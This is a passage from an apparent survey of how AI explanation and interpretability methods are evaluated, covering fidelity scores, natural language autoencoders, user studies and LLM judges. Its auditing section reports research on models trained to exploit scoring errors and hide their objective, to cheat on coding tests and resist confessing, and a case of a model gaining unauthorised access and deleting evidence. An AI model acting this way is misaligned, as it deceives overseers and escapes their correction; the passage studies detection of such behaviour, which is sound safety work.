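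A label can also fail to cover everything a feature responds to. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes how a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to the label. An evaluator who tested the label only on the passages that activated the feature most strongly would miss this.

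Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that individual neurons are much more readable than most researchers believed. He estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function, often with minor related ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), considers this important work but warns against comparing the 90% directly with an earlier figure of 1.7%. The number of neurons that count as interpretable depends on how much untidiness the evaluator tolerates.

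Even a perfect score would only show when a feature is active. To find out whether the feature affects the answer, researchers have to change its activity and see whether the output changes.

NLAs need different measures, because each description covers a single activation. The training measure is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 if the rebuilt activation is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average:

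variance explained = 1 − average squared error ÷ variance of the activations

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions that score well on this measure are also useful and true. For usefulness, a language model answered questions from the description alone, such as what the text was about or which of ten passages came next. For truth, a language model split the description into claims and checked each against the original text. The table gives the results for four NLAs released by Anthropic.

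| Model described | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions are useful even though the text doesn't support most of their claims. In one example, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but supplied three wrong names. A wrong name can still help to rebuild the activation if what matters is that a real name appears at that point.

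Training made both tendencies stronger. Lek and colleagues compared each description with the description of a closely related text, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" for "Alice lent Bob a book". At the start of training, the right description typically made the correct answer two to three times as probable as the related one did. After a few hundred updates, this rose to three to eleven times. Unsupported claims and writing faults also increased as the rebuilt activations improved.

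The truth check is also limited because it compares claims with the text, when the description is supposed to be about the model. If a model represents a conversation as a test, a description that mentions testing could be right even though nothing in the text supports it. Auditors look for such claims, but the check can't distinguish them from made-up ones.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a hint test, whose answer doesn't depend on the text alone. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When it got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and checked whether its answer changed. A language model then tried to tell from the natural language autoencoder's description whether the mark had caused the error.

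The descriptions improved on this test during the first 100 rounds of training, but neither the remaining 400 rounds nor several changes to the design helped further. On two other tests, longer training made the descriptions worse while the rebuilt activations kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, in which case better descriptions of them would not help.

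They also tested whether descriptions reveal something the model can't report. Qwen3-8B was better at working out an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the essay alone. An auditor with access to a stronger model should compare any tool with the simpler option of giving that model the text.

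### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Counterfactual simulation tests what a reader can learn from a language model's explanation. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues describe a model that answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model will also answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, whether or not it is true about birds. Chen's team found that explanations often led to wrong predictions, and that plausible explanations were no better.

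Mayne and colleagues ran the largest recent version, with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Most pairs came from real records that differed in at most two features, for example two patients of different ages. A predictor saw the model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, with and without the explanation. The main score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

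normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations that raise accuracy from 70% to 79% remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so they score 30%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%, which corresponds to accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no such trend among the commercial models.

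Some explanations were misleading. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The five predictors were also language models, so these results, like those of Poché and colleagues, are only indirect evidence about people. People might benefit less from the explanations, because they tire of reading thousands of them, or more, because their predictions may be worse to begin with.

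Mayne and colleagues also tested where the benefit came from. When they replaced each explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer, the predictions got worse, even when the other model was stronger. They conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of this when they trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect one of them. The other model did as well as the one predicting itself. These results may not conflict. A model's explanation could reveal its habits, such as which symptoms it tends to mention, even if the model has no special view of its own workings, and training would let another model learn the same habits.

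*ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) used human participants to check explanations rather than to predict a model. The participants, 16 AI researchers and practitioners, looked for faulty explanations of answers about images, and for doubtful automated scores of those explanations. They found more potential problems when using interactive charts than when using a spreadsheet-style display. This result is useful to anyone with thousands of explanations to review, though the count doesn't show how many of the potential problems were real.

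### Auditing experiments

Researchers who investigate a model before its release want to know whether it has a dangerous flaw. In an auditing experiment, one team trains a flaw into a model, and others try to find it without knowing what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether teams of people could find a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to exploit errors in the systems that score its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could inspect the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it.

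The experiment showed that an audit can succeed against a model trained to hide its aim, but it did not show which tool was responsible. The successful teams had several advantages, including sparse autoencoders and the ability to search the training data. To measure the effect of one tool, another group would need everything except that tool. The same people cannot repeat the audit because they now know the answer.

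In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They trained 14 flaws into models, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and hostility to AI regulation. They used two methods to teach each flaw and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses at the flaw. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

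| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies many opening words for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
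| Steering, which alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals. Without the helper, they did no better than ordinary chat, mainly because the agent rarely used them or used them badly.

Tools that read or alter the model's internals gave mixed results. On models that had learned their flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average for any type of model, but they helped in some cases. They raised the number of runs in which the agent found one model's hostility to AI regulation from 1 to 8 of 16, though three other tools raised it to 14 or 15.

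A tool could also reveal the right evidence without helping the agent. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder listed features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Misleading evidence did more damage. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

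AuditBench did not include NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with an NLA outperformed the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This is encouraging, but one model is a narrow test, because AuditBench results varied so much with how the researchers had trained the model.

The comparison with ordinary chat matters because simple methods have often been hard to beat. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of detecting a concept in a model's activations and of steering its output towards the concept. For steering, asking the model in the prompt worked better than every method that altered its internals. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Sparse autoencoders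 were not competitive at either task. These results show that an evaluator should test the simple method before crediting the complicated one. However, AxBench involved no investigators and no hidden flaw, so it doesn't show that sparse autoencoder features are useless for exploring a model when nobody knows which concept to look for.

### Whether a planted flaw is a real task

The experiment by Marks and colleagues is application-grounded by Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, because experts did a simplified version of a real job. The simplification has a large advantage, because planting a flaw in the model gives the audit a known answer. The fraud analysts' past payments already had known outcomes, but an auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether there was anything to find.

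AuditBench is harder to classify because its investigator is an AI agent. If the tool being tested is meant for human auditors, the agent is only a simulated user, and people might make better use of a list of features than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. But developers also want to use AI agents to audit new models. For that purpose, the agent is the intended user, and its failure to follow up on good evidence is a direct finding about the tool.

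The more serious doubt is that planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that develop by themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this, because training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internals. For instance, researchers have trained models to keep a word secret. One successful way to find the word is to list the concepts active just before the model replies and pick out any that don't appear in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this works because the planted word is out of place. When an ordinary model makes a mistake, the cause is usually something in the prompt, where it looks normal.

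The researchers tested this with mistakes nobody had planted. For example, when explaining a piece of code that produces random whole numbers from 2 to 11, the model Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers changed the names "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. They collected many such cases by having an AI agent look for odd behaviour and edit the prompt to find the cause.

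A second agent read each conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. The researchers counted an edit as changing the behaviour if its rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 or less. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder, an NLA or an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about activations. None of the three tools improved the predictions, although all had helped to find planted flaws. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly included the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

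This test is a proxy too, because anyone who can edit the prompt can find the answer without a tool. Auditors most need help when no such edit exists, for example when they suspect that a model behaved well because it recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues also had to exclude tools that alter activations, since using them would come close to running the experiment. The result is a reason for caution about the harder cases, but it can't settle them.

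Auditors already use these tools on real flaws. Bazzani and Mossing describe how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained access it should not have had and then removed the evidence. The NLA's output described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Investigations like this are real tasks, but they rarely have an answer key or a comparison group. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an NLA's output had suggested a cause for a model's strange behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA may still have helped the auditors choose between several reasonable guesses, but nobody measured that benefit.

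Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless moved towards such practical uses and away from trying to explain the whole network. Google DeepMind's team had made the same shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey reports that tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors Anthropic runs on models in use. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

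## Studies that compare cheaper measures with human results

A computed score is useful as a proxy only if explanations with better scores help people more. A simplified task is useful only if its results also hold for real decisions. Researchers have often assumed that these conditions are met and have seldom tested them.

### Setting fidelity at exact levels

Baer and colleagues varied the fidelity of an explanation and measured how well 200 people could then predict an AI's decisions. They created both the data and the AI, so they knew exactly what the right explanation was. Each case was a jagged line of 200 points with a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, at a random place. The AI put lines with the peak in Class A and lines with the valley in Class B. The rest of the line had bumps and dips of similar size, so people needed the explanation, a heatmap laid over the line, to know which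 one determined the class. The heatmap showed where to look but not which class the shape belonged to.

The researchers lowered the fidelity by sliding the highlighted region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the true feature. Each participant saw only one level of fidelity and made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 test predictions without it. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

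| Overlap with the true feature | Average accuracy | People who could state the AI's rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% fidelity than at 100%, and significantly lower at 70% than at 85%. It hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a fall of 10 percentage points or more. They suggest that there is a threshold between 100% and 70% fidelity, below which losing more fidelity does not reduce accuracy further.

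The pattern could also be a floor effect. People at 70% were already close to guessing, so they could hardly do worse at 55%. Estimated performance fell by similar amounts between 100% and 85% (6.6 points) and between 85% and 70% (8.1 points), which would fit a steady decline that stops near the level of guessing.

The comparison between 100% and 85% fidelity was inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval ran from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better at 85%, so the small loss of fidelity may have done serious harm or none. Baer and colleagues think real methods could plausibly differ in fidelity by this much, so developers would like to know whether such differences matter.

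With perfect heatmaps (100% overlap), 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of their predictions right. Most of the others seem to have learned little, and many scored near chance. Lower fidelity mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict well, and at 70% and 55% nobody scored above 75%. Only 12 of the 23 good predictors could state the rule. Across the four groups, another 23 people described only the highlighted areas and never mentioned the shape of the line underneath. High fidelity was therefore necessary but not sufficient for good predictions in this task. Since every participant saw a heatmap, the experiment can't show whether the inaccurate ones misled people or were merely useless.

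Ratings of the heatmaps fell much less than accuracy did. At 100% overlap, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although almost nobody understood it. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy at 100% overlap (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question), but most had almost no correlation with it at the lower levels. At 70% and 55%, nearly everyone was guessing, so accuracy varied little and a correlation was unlikely. At 85%, however, some people still predicted well and others badly, yet most of the ratings differed little between them.

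The experiment shows that overlap with a known answer can predict understanding, at least when the differences are large. It doesn't show this for deletion and similar scores, which evaluators use on real models because those models have no known answer.

### Comparing methods that already exist

Other researchers have scored existing explanation methods for fidelity and checked whether people do better with the high-scoring ones. This approach has the advantage of using real models. But the methods differ in other ways, such as how scattered their heatmaps look, so a difference in people's results may have nothing to do with fidelity.

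Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran the largest of these studies, with 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants learned from 15 images how a classifier behaved, and after every five they predicted its output for seven new images without any explanation. The researchers used three pairs of classes:

- Huskies and wolves, which the classifier told apart by the background. The explanation should help people to discover this bias.
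- Two families of leaves that lay people can't easily distinguish, so that the explanation had to teach them what the classifier had found.
- Kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. The explanation should help people to understand its failures.

A method's usefulness score was the accuracy of people who had learned with its explanations divided by the accuracy of people who had seen no explanations, averaged over the three tests. A score of 1 means the explanations gave no benefit.

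| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Colin and colleagues then compared these scores with a fidelity score from the deletion test. The relationship was weak and may have been negative. On both tasks where explanations helped, the least useful methods had some of the highest fidelity scores. Heatmap complexity predicted usefulness somewhat better. The simplest maps were the most useful for huskies and wolves, but the result for leaves was inconclusive.

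The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. A heatmap only shows people where to look. That is enough when it highlights the snow behind a husky, because snow looks nothing like grass. When it highlights a fox's ears, people still have to work out what about the ears matters, which could explain why no method helped with the foxes. The researchers tested this idea on only three pairs of classes, so it needs confirmation on others.

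It is also unclear why the deletion score failed. Fidelity may matter less than researchers assume, or the score may measure fidelity badly, since it depends heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels. Baer and colleagues' results favour the second explanation, because people did much worse when fidelity alone fell far enough.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, showed 320 lay participants an image, a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw an explanation. On images from 1,000 mostly everyday categories, people were right 72.4% of the time with the confidence score alone, 72.6% with a GradCAM heatmap, 73.9% with an Extremal Perturbation heatmap and 76.1% with three similar training images. On dog breeds, however, people did significantly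 worse with Extremal Perturbation or the similar images than with the confidence score alone.

Nguyen and colleagues also used three common measures to score how well the heatmaps covered a box that people had drawn around the object. All three correlated poorly with people's accuracy. This is good evidence against using such boxes to choose an explanation for catching errors, but there are three reasons to expect the result. First, the boxes measure plausibility. Second, the researchers computed the scores only on images that the classifier had labelled correctly, although it had mislabelled two thirds of the images in the experiment. Third, the heatmaps did not differ significantly in how much they helped on everyday images, so there was almost no difference for the scores to predict. People were 72.1% accurate even with a heatmap from a program that finds the most conspicuous object without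 consulting the classifier.

Kares and colleagues (2025) compared three saliency methods using people's ratings, objective tests of understanding and computed measures. Baer and colleagues report that the three kinds of evaluation disagreed about which method was best. With only three methods, small differences can change which one ranks first, so the result is stronger evidence that the choice of evaluation matters than it is about which evaluation to trust.

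### Counterfactual measures and people's ratings

Liedeker and colleagues compared seven measures for counterfactual explanations with human ratings. They selected 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and asked 167 online participants to rate 12 each, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. The questions covered accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Because the five answers mostly rose and fell together, the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

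Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score. The trust score checks how much closer the altered case lies to training examples of its new class than to examples of any other class. Its correlation was 0.31, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation in quality. The correlations for the other six measures were all smaller than 0.1.

Some correlations for individual subjects were larger than the overall figures, and they differed in direction. For mushrooms, measures such as the number and size of the changes had negative correlations with several ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, the significant correlations were mostly positive, from 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlations were significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted small changes in the mushroom explanations and fuller information in the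 obesity ones. This conclusion is uncertain because 1 was the best answer on their scale and 4 the worst, and they don't mention reversing the scores. If they didn't reverse them, people's preferences were the opposite. Either way, no measure had the same relationship with people's ratings for all three subjects.

Combining the measures did not help. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with several kinds of predictive model, and tested each model on explanations left out of its training data. Random forests did best, but on average they predicted the ratings less accurately than always guessing the mean would have. The best forest explained 33% of the variation in satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. But it was picked from 127 attempts on only 25 explanations, so much of that result was probably due to chance.

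The study could reliably detect only large effects. Within one subject, it had an 80% chance of finding a correlation of 0.5. Liedeker and colleagues argue that this is enough, because a measure with a correlation below 0.3 would have little practical use. That is reasonable if the measure is meant to replace human ratings, but less so if a developer only wants to discard the worst tenth of the explanations before showing the rest to people.

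The study also compared the measures with people's opinions, and did not test whether participants understood the model better or made better decisions. Some of the measures, such as completeness, are meant to reflect how the model works, which the raters could not see. Such a measure could reflect the model perfectly and still have no correlation with what people like.

### Two readings of a weak correlation

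A weak correlation with human results may mean that a measure is an invalid proxy. It may also mean that the study was too small, or its explanations too similar, to reveal a link. Evaluators should abandon an invalid measure but retest one whose validity is still uncertain.

A study with many participants can still detect less than its size suggests. Colin and colleagues had 1,150 participants but compared only six methods for each pair of classes. A correlation based on six points must reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant. More participants would make each point more accurate but would not add more points.

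Disagreement among raters also weakens correlations. If a computed measure has no random error, the usual correction is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the human scores)

Reliability ranges from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). With a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as 0.42. In Liedeker and colleagues' study, individual raters agreed little, and even their average ratings had modest reliability.

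Uniform explanations have a similar effect. All 85 counterfactuals came from the same method, and all of them changed the model's output. Their quality scores had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on a scale from 1 to 4. A measure that could easily separate good counterfactuals from terrible ones might fail to rank 85 that are all fairly good. The foxes are an extreme case because no method helped anyone, so there was no usefulness to measure.

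Some of the evidence favours the first reading. With 85 explanations, an observed correlation of 0.1 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.12 to 0.31, so a strong overall link between those measures and the ratings is unlikely. Diversity, which measures how independent the changed features are of one another, had clearly negative correlations for mushrooms and clearly positive ones for obesity. This change of sign is hard to attribute to chance, which makes diversity a poor candidate for a general measure of what people like. But a measure might still be valid for one subject area. With only 25 explanations for heart disease, a true correlation of almost 0.4 could have appeared as zero.

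Baer and colleagues avoided most of these problems by setting the fidelity levels themselves, over a wide range, and testing about 50 people at each level. They found a link between a computed property and human understanding that comparisons of ready-made methods had not shown. Their result at 85% was inconclusive, which shows that the difficulty soon returns when the explanations are nearly equally good.

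### From predicting the AI to deciding with it

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the second link, between simplified tasks and real ones, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They recruited two groups from the same source and gave each a different task using the same 24 photographs of meals. An AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. In the first task, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people made the decision themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

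The explanations came in two forms. One showed four similar plates for which the AI had fat content data, and participants had to work out what the plates had in common. The other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Participants saw one form for half of the meals and the other for the rest.

| | Predicting the AI | Deciding with the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with similar plates | 64% | 78% when the AI was right, 63% when it was wrong |
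| Accuracy with ingredients | 64% | 81% when the AI was right, 48% when it was wrong |
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |

The most important difference in the second task did not appear in the first. People predicted the AI's answers equally well with both explanations, even on the cases where the explanation was wrong (40% and 41%). But when they made the decisions themselves, they overruled a mistaken AI significantly more often with the explanation that showed similar plates. Trust and preference also reversed between the tasks. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

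They argue that the first task forces people to study the AI's explanation because they can't answer without it, while people deciding about a meal can skip it. Participants in the first task found the ingredient lists more demanding. In the second task, people may have avoided this effort by accepting the AI's recommendation, perhaps trusting it more because its explanation looked like hard work.

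A small follow-up supports this account. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which made them pay attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction task. Interviewing people while they work may therefore change the behaviour that evaluators want to observe.

The second task also shows that preference is a poor guide to performance. People preferred the ingredient lists, trusted them more and found them more helpful, yet caught fewer errors with them. In the prediction task, people happened to prefer the explanation that later worked better, although neither explanation led to higher accuracy in that task.

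Buçinca and colleagues classify their decision task as application-grounded because members of the public are the intended users of a nutrition aid. It would be more accurate to call it a realistic decision task, because the participants were Mechanical Turk workers who looked at photographs for about ten minutes, the researchers had scripted the AI's answers and mistakes, and nobody had to eat the meal or face the consequences of the decision. The study shows that people can respond differently to an explanation when they decide than when they predict. It doesn't show whether either result would hold for dietitians or for patients managing their own diets.

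The prediction task was also a weak test. The AI was right about 75% of the meals and participants knew the true fat content, so anyone who assumed that the AI was always right would have scored 75%, but participants averaged 64%. A better test, with separate practice and test cases, might have detected a difference between the explanations. Still, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar mismatch with apartment prices, where the people who best predicted the model's output were worse at correcting its mistake.

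Buçinca and colleagues changed the task but kept the same kind of people. Nguyen and colleagues also recruited 11 AI experts, which allows a small test of changing the people. The experts did significantly better with similar training images than with GradCAM, as lay people had on everyday images. This is encouraging for tests with lay participants. But recognising everyday objects takes no special training, so we can't infer much from the result about work like diagnosis, where experts know things that lay people don't.

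*Graphionale* (2026) confirms that people can give higher ratings to the explanation format that helps them less. It compared graphs of a language model's reasoning with plain text. On verbal problems, the graphs reduced excessive trust and helped people correct errors, but people were less satisfied with them. On visual puzzles, the graphs made people worse at judging when to trust the model, yet people were more satisfied with them and found them more helpful.

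Self-reports may still be useful despite this. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) points out that earlier studies leave two explanations open: people's reports may generally fail to match their behaviour, or researchers may be asking about the wrong thing, since satisfaction and trust are different from being able to anticipate what a system will do. It also cites a meta-analysis of ordinary software by Nielsen and Levy, which found that subjective and objective usability were positively correlated overall but could still lead to contradictory conclusions in a given case.

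### Simulated users

A trained program might replace human participants when computed scores are too remote from people's tasks and experiments are too expensive. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) call this approach a SimEval in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. The evaluator chooses a task, such as finding a fault in a model, collects exactly the information that a participant would see, and trains a machine learning model to give the right answer from it. If the trained model is more accurate with one type of explanation than with another, the first type contains more information useful for the task.

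Chen and colleagues tested simulated users on forward simulation, counterfactual reasoning and debugging. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of experiments with users, reports that the simulated users reproduced the significant differences between types of explanation that had appeared with people. But it warns that simulated users can't yet replace people, partly because they don't share human biases.

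Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, applied the method to the second experiment with the fraud analysts. They trained a random forest on 1,000 payments for each type of explanation and tested it on the 500 payments that the analysts had seen with that type. The table shows the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. (They recalculated the analysts' results, which is why the figure for the score alone is 9.2% here instead of 8.9%.)

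| Information besides the payment details | Simulated user | Analysts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% |

No explanation was significantly better than the score alone for either the simulated users or the analysts. Martin and colleagues consider this agreement initial evidence for the method, and suggest that the shop could have used it to look for better explanations before taking up the analysts' time.

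The evidence is weak, however, because any test too crude to detect a difference would also have matched the analysts' result. On average, LIME was the worst of the three explanations for both simulated users and analysts. But SHAP and TreeInterpreter reduced the simulated users' losses and slightly increased the analysts', so the two sets of averages differ on whether explanations help at all. None of these differences is reliable. A more convincing test would use explanations that have clearly helped or harmed professionals.

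Agreement on individual payments was modest. Martin and colleagues measured how often the simulated user gave a higher fraud score to a payment the analyst had rejected than to one the analyst had accepted. The simulated users did so 67.5% to 73.1% of the time, depending on the explanation, compared with 50% expected by chance. The shop's original fraud score did about as well (69.5% to 73.4%), so training a simulated user did not improve predictions of what a particular analyst would do.

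This matters less because a SimEval is meant to estimate how much useful information an explanation contains, not to imitate anyone's thinking. If a well-trained model can't use an explanation to make better decisions, people may not be able to either, unless they bring knowledge that the model lacks. A good result is harder to interpret because the forest receives every number on the screen, while an analyst has about a minute and may never look at the panel.

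Simulated users are also an inexpensive way to find new designs worth testing. When Martin and colleagues removed the payment details and left only the score and the explanation, losses hardly changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2%) but rose to 15.2% with LIME. Perhaps analysts using TreeInterpreter could work faster without the payment details. Only an experiment with analysts could confirm this, but the result gives developers a reason to run one for TreeInterpreter and not for LIME.

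### Models that predict human ratings

Another substitute learns from human feedback to predict how people would judge an explanation. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) describes one such measure, PASTA, and introduces its own system, REX, which learns to recognise poor explanations so that a model can withhold its output and pass the case to a person. REX combines human judgements with computed scores for fidelity and stability.

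On five data sets, REX ranked a good explanation above a poor one in 67% to 99% of pairs. Stradiotti and colleagues simulated the human judgements by rule, so these figures don't measure agreement with people. An explanation counted as good only if it was also faithful and stable by computed measures, and REX received those measures as inputs, which made its task easier. The researchers also collected 1,050 explanations with five human annotations each, and report that REX beat the alternatives on these too.

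A successful predictor of ratings would save money on questionnaires, but it would also learn people's liking for plausible explanations, true or false.

### Language models as judges

Language models can rate explanations without any special training. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two models, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model, with 38 people. The people and models classified iris flowers from their measurements, with a LIME explanation, similar examples or no explanation, and then rated what they had received.

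All three judges rated having no explanation lowest, but they differed on harder distinctions. GPT-4o rated LIME and the similar examples significantly differently on all five questions, while people rated them about the same. Explanations improved people's accuracy at classifying the flowers but made no significant difference to GPT-4o's, so a developer who had tested them on GPT-4o would have concluded that they didn't help.

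Wang and colleagues ran each language model 38 times to match the number of people, but repeated runs of one model aren't equivalent to responses from separate people. GPT-4o's answers varied so little between runs that even tiny differences between explanations became highly significant. The study reports whether the average ratings differed, but not how closely the judges agreed about individual explanations.

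Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, report agreement between language models and people. A language model wrote explanations for film recommendations from prompts that contained different information. Fourteen language models and 216 people then rated the explanations on six qualities, including satisfaction and transparency. The researchers measured agreement on the ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, and agreement on rank order with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1.

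Of the judges, a Grok model agreed most closely with people, with an alpha of 0.446 and a tau of 0.409. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.409 means that the judge and the people ordered about 70% of pairs of explanations the same way. Larger models tended to agree with people more than smaller ones.

People agreed even less with one another, with an alpha between 0.04 and 0.11 among participants who rated the same kind of explanation. A language model's low score therefore partly reflects the lack of a settled human opinion to match. Language models also varied less than people did, so a panel of them would make human opinion look more uniform than it is.

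The average ratings were close for four of the five kinds of explanation that people saw. Both people and language models ranked a short text based only on the recommender's actual path from a film the user had watched to the new one last. People's favourite came from a prompt that asked for transparency but contained nothing about the user's tastes or how the recommender worked, so any such details in the text were invented. The language models ranked it second. Wardatzky and colleagues conclude that neither people nor language models reliably notice false content, and recommend checking the facts in an explanation separately, whether people or models rate it.

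## How often each level is used, what it costs and how to choose

Cheaper measures don't reliably predict results with people, so it matters how often researchers test explanations with people. In three reviews, the share of papers that did so ranged from 0.7% to 22%.

### Three counts

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable, while 58% included some quantitative evaluation and 22% reported a study with people. Only 23% of those studies used domain experts, so about 5% of all the papers had an application-grounded evaluation. The share with user studies stayed around 20% over the years, while the share with quantitative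 evaluation rose slightly.

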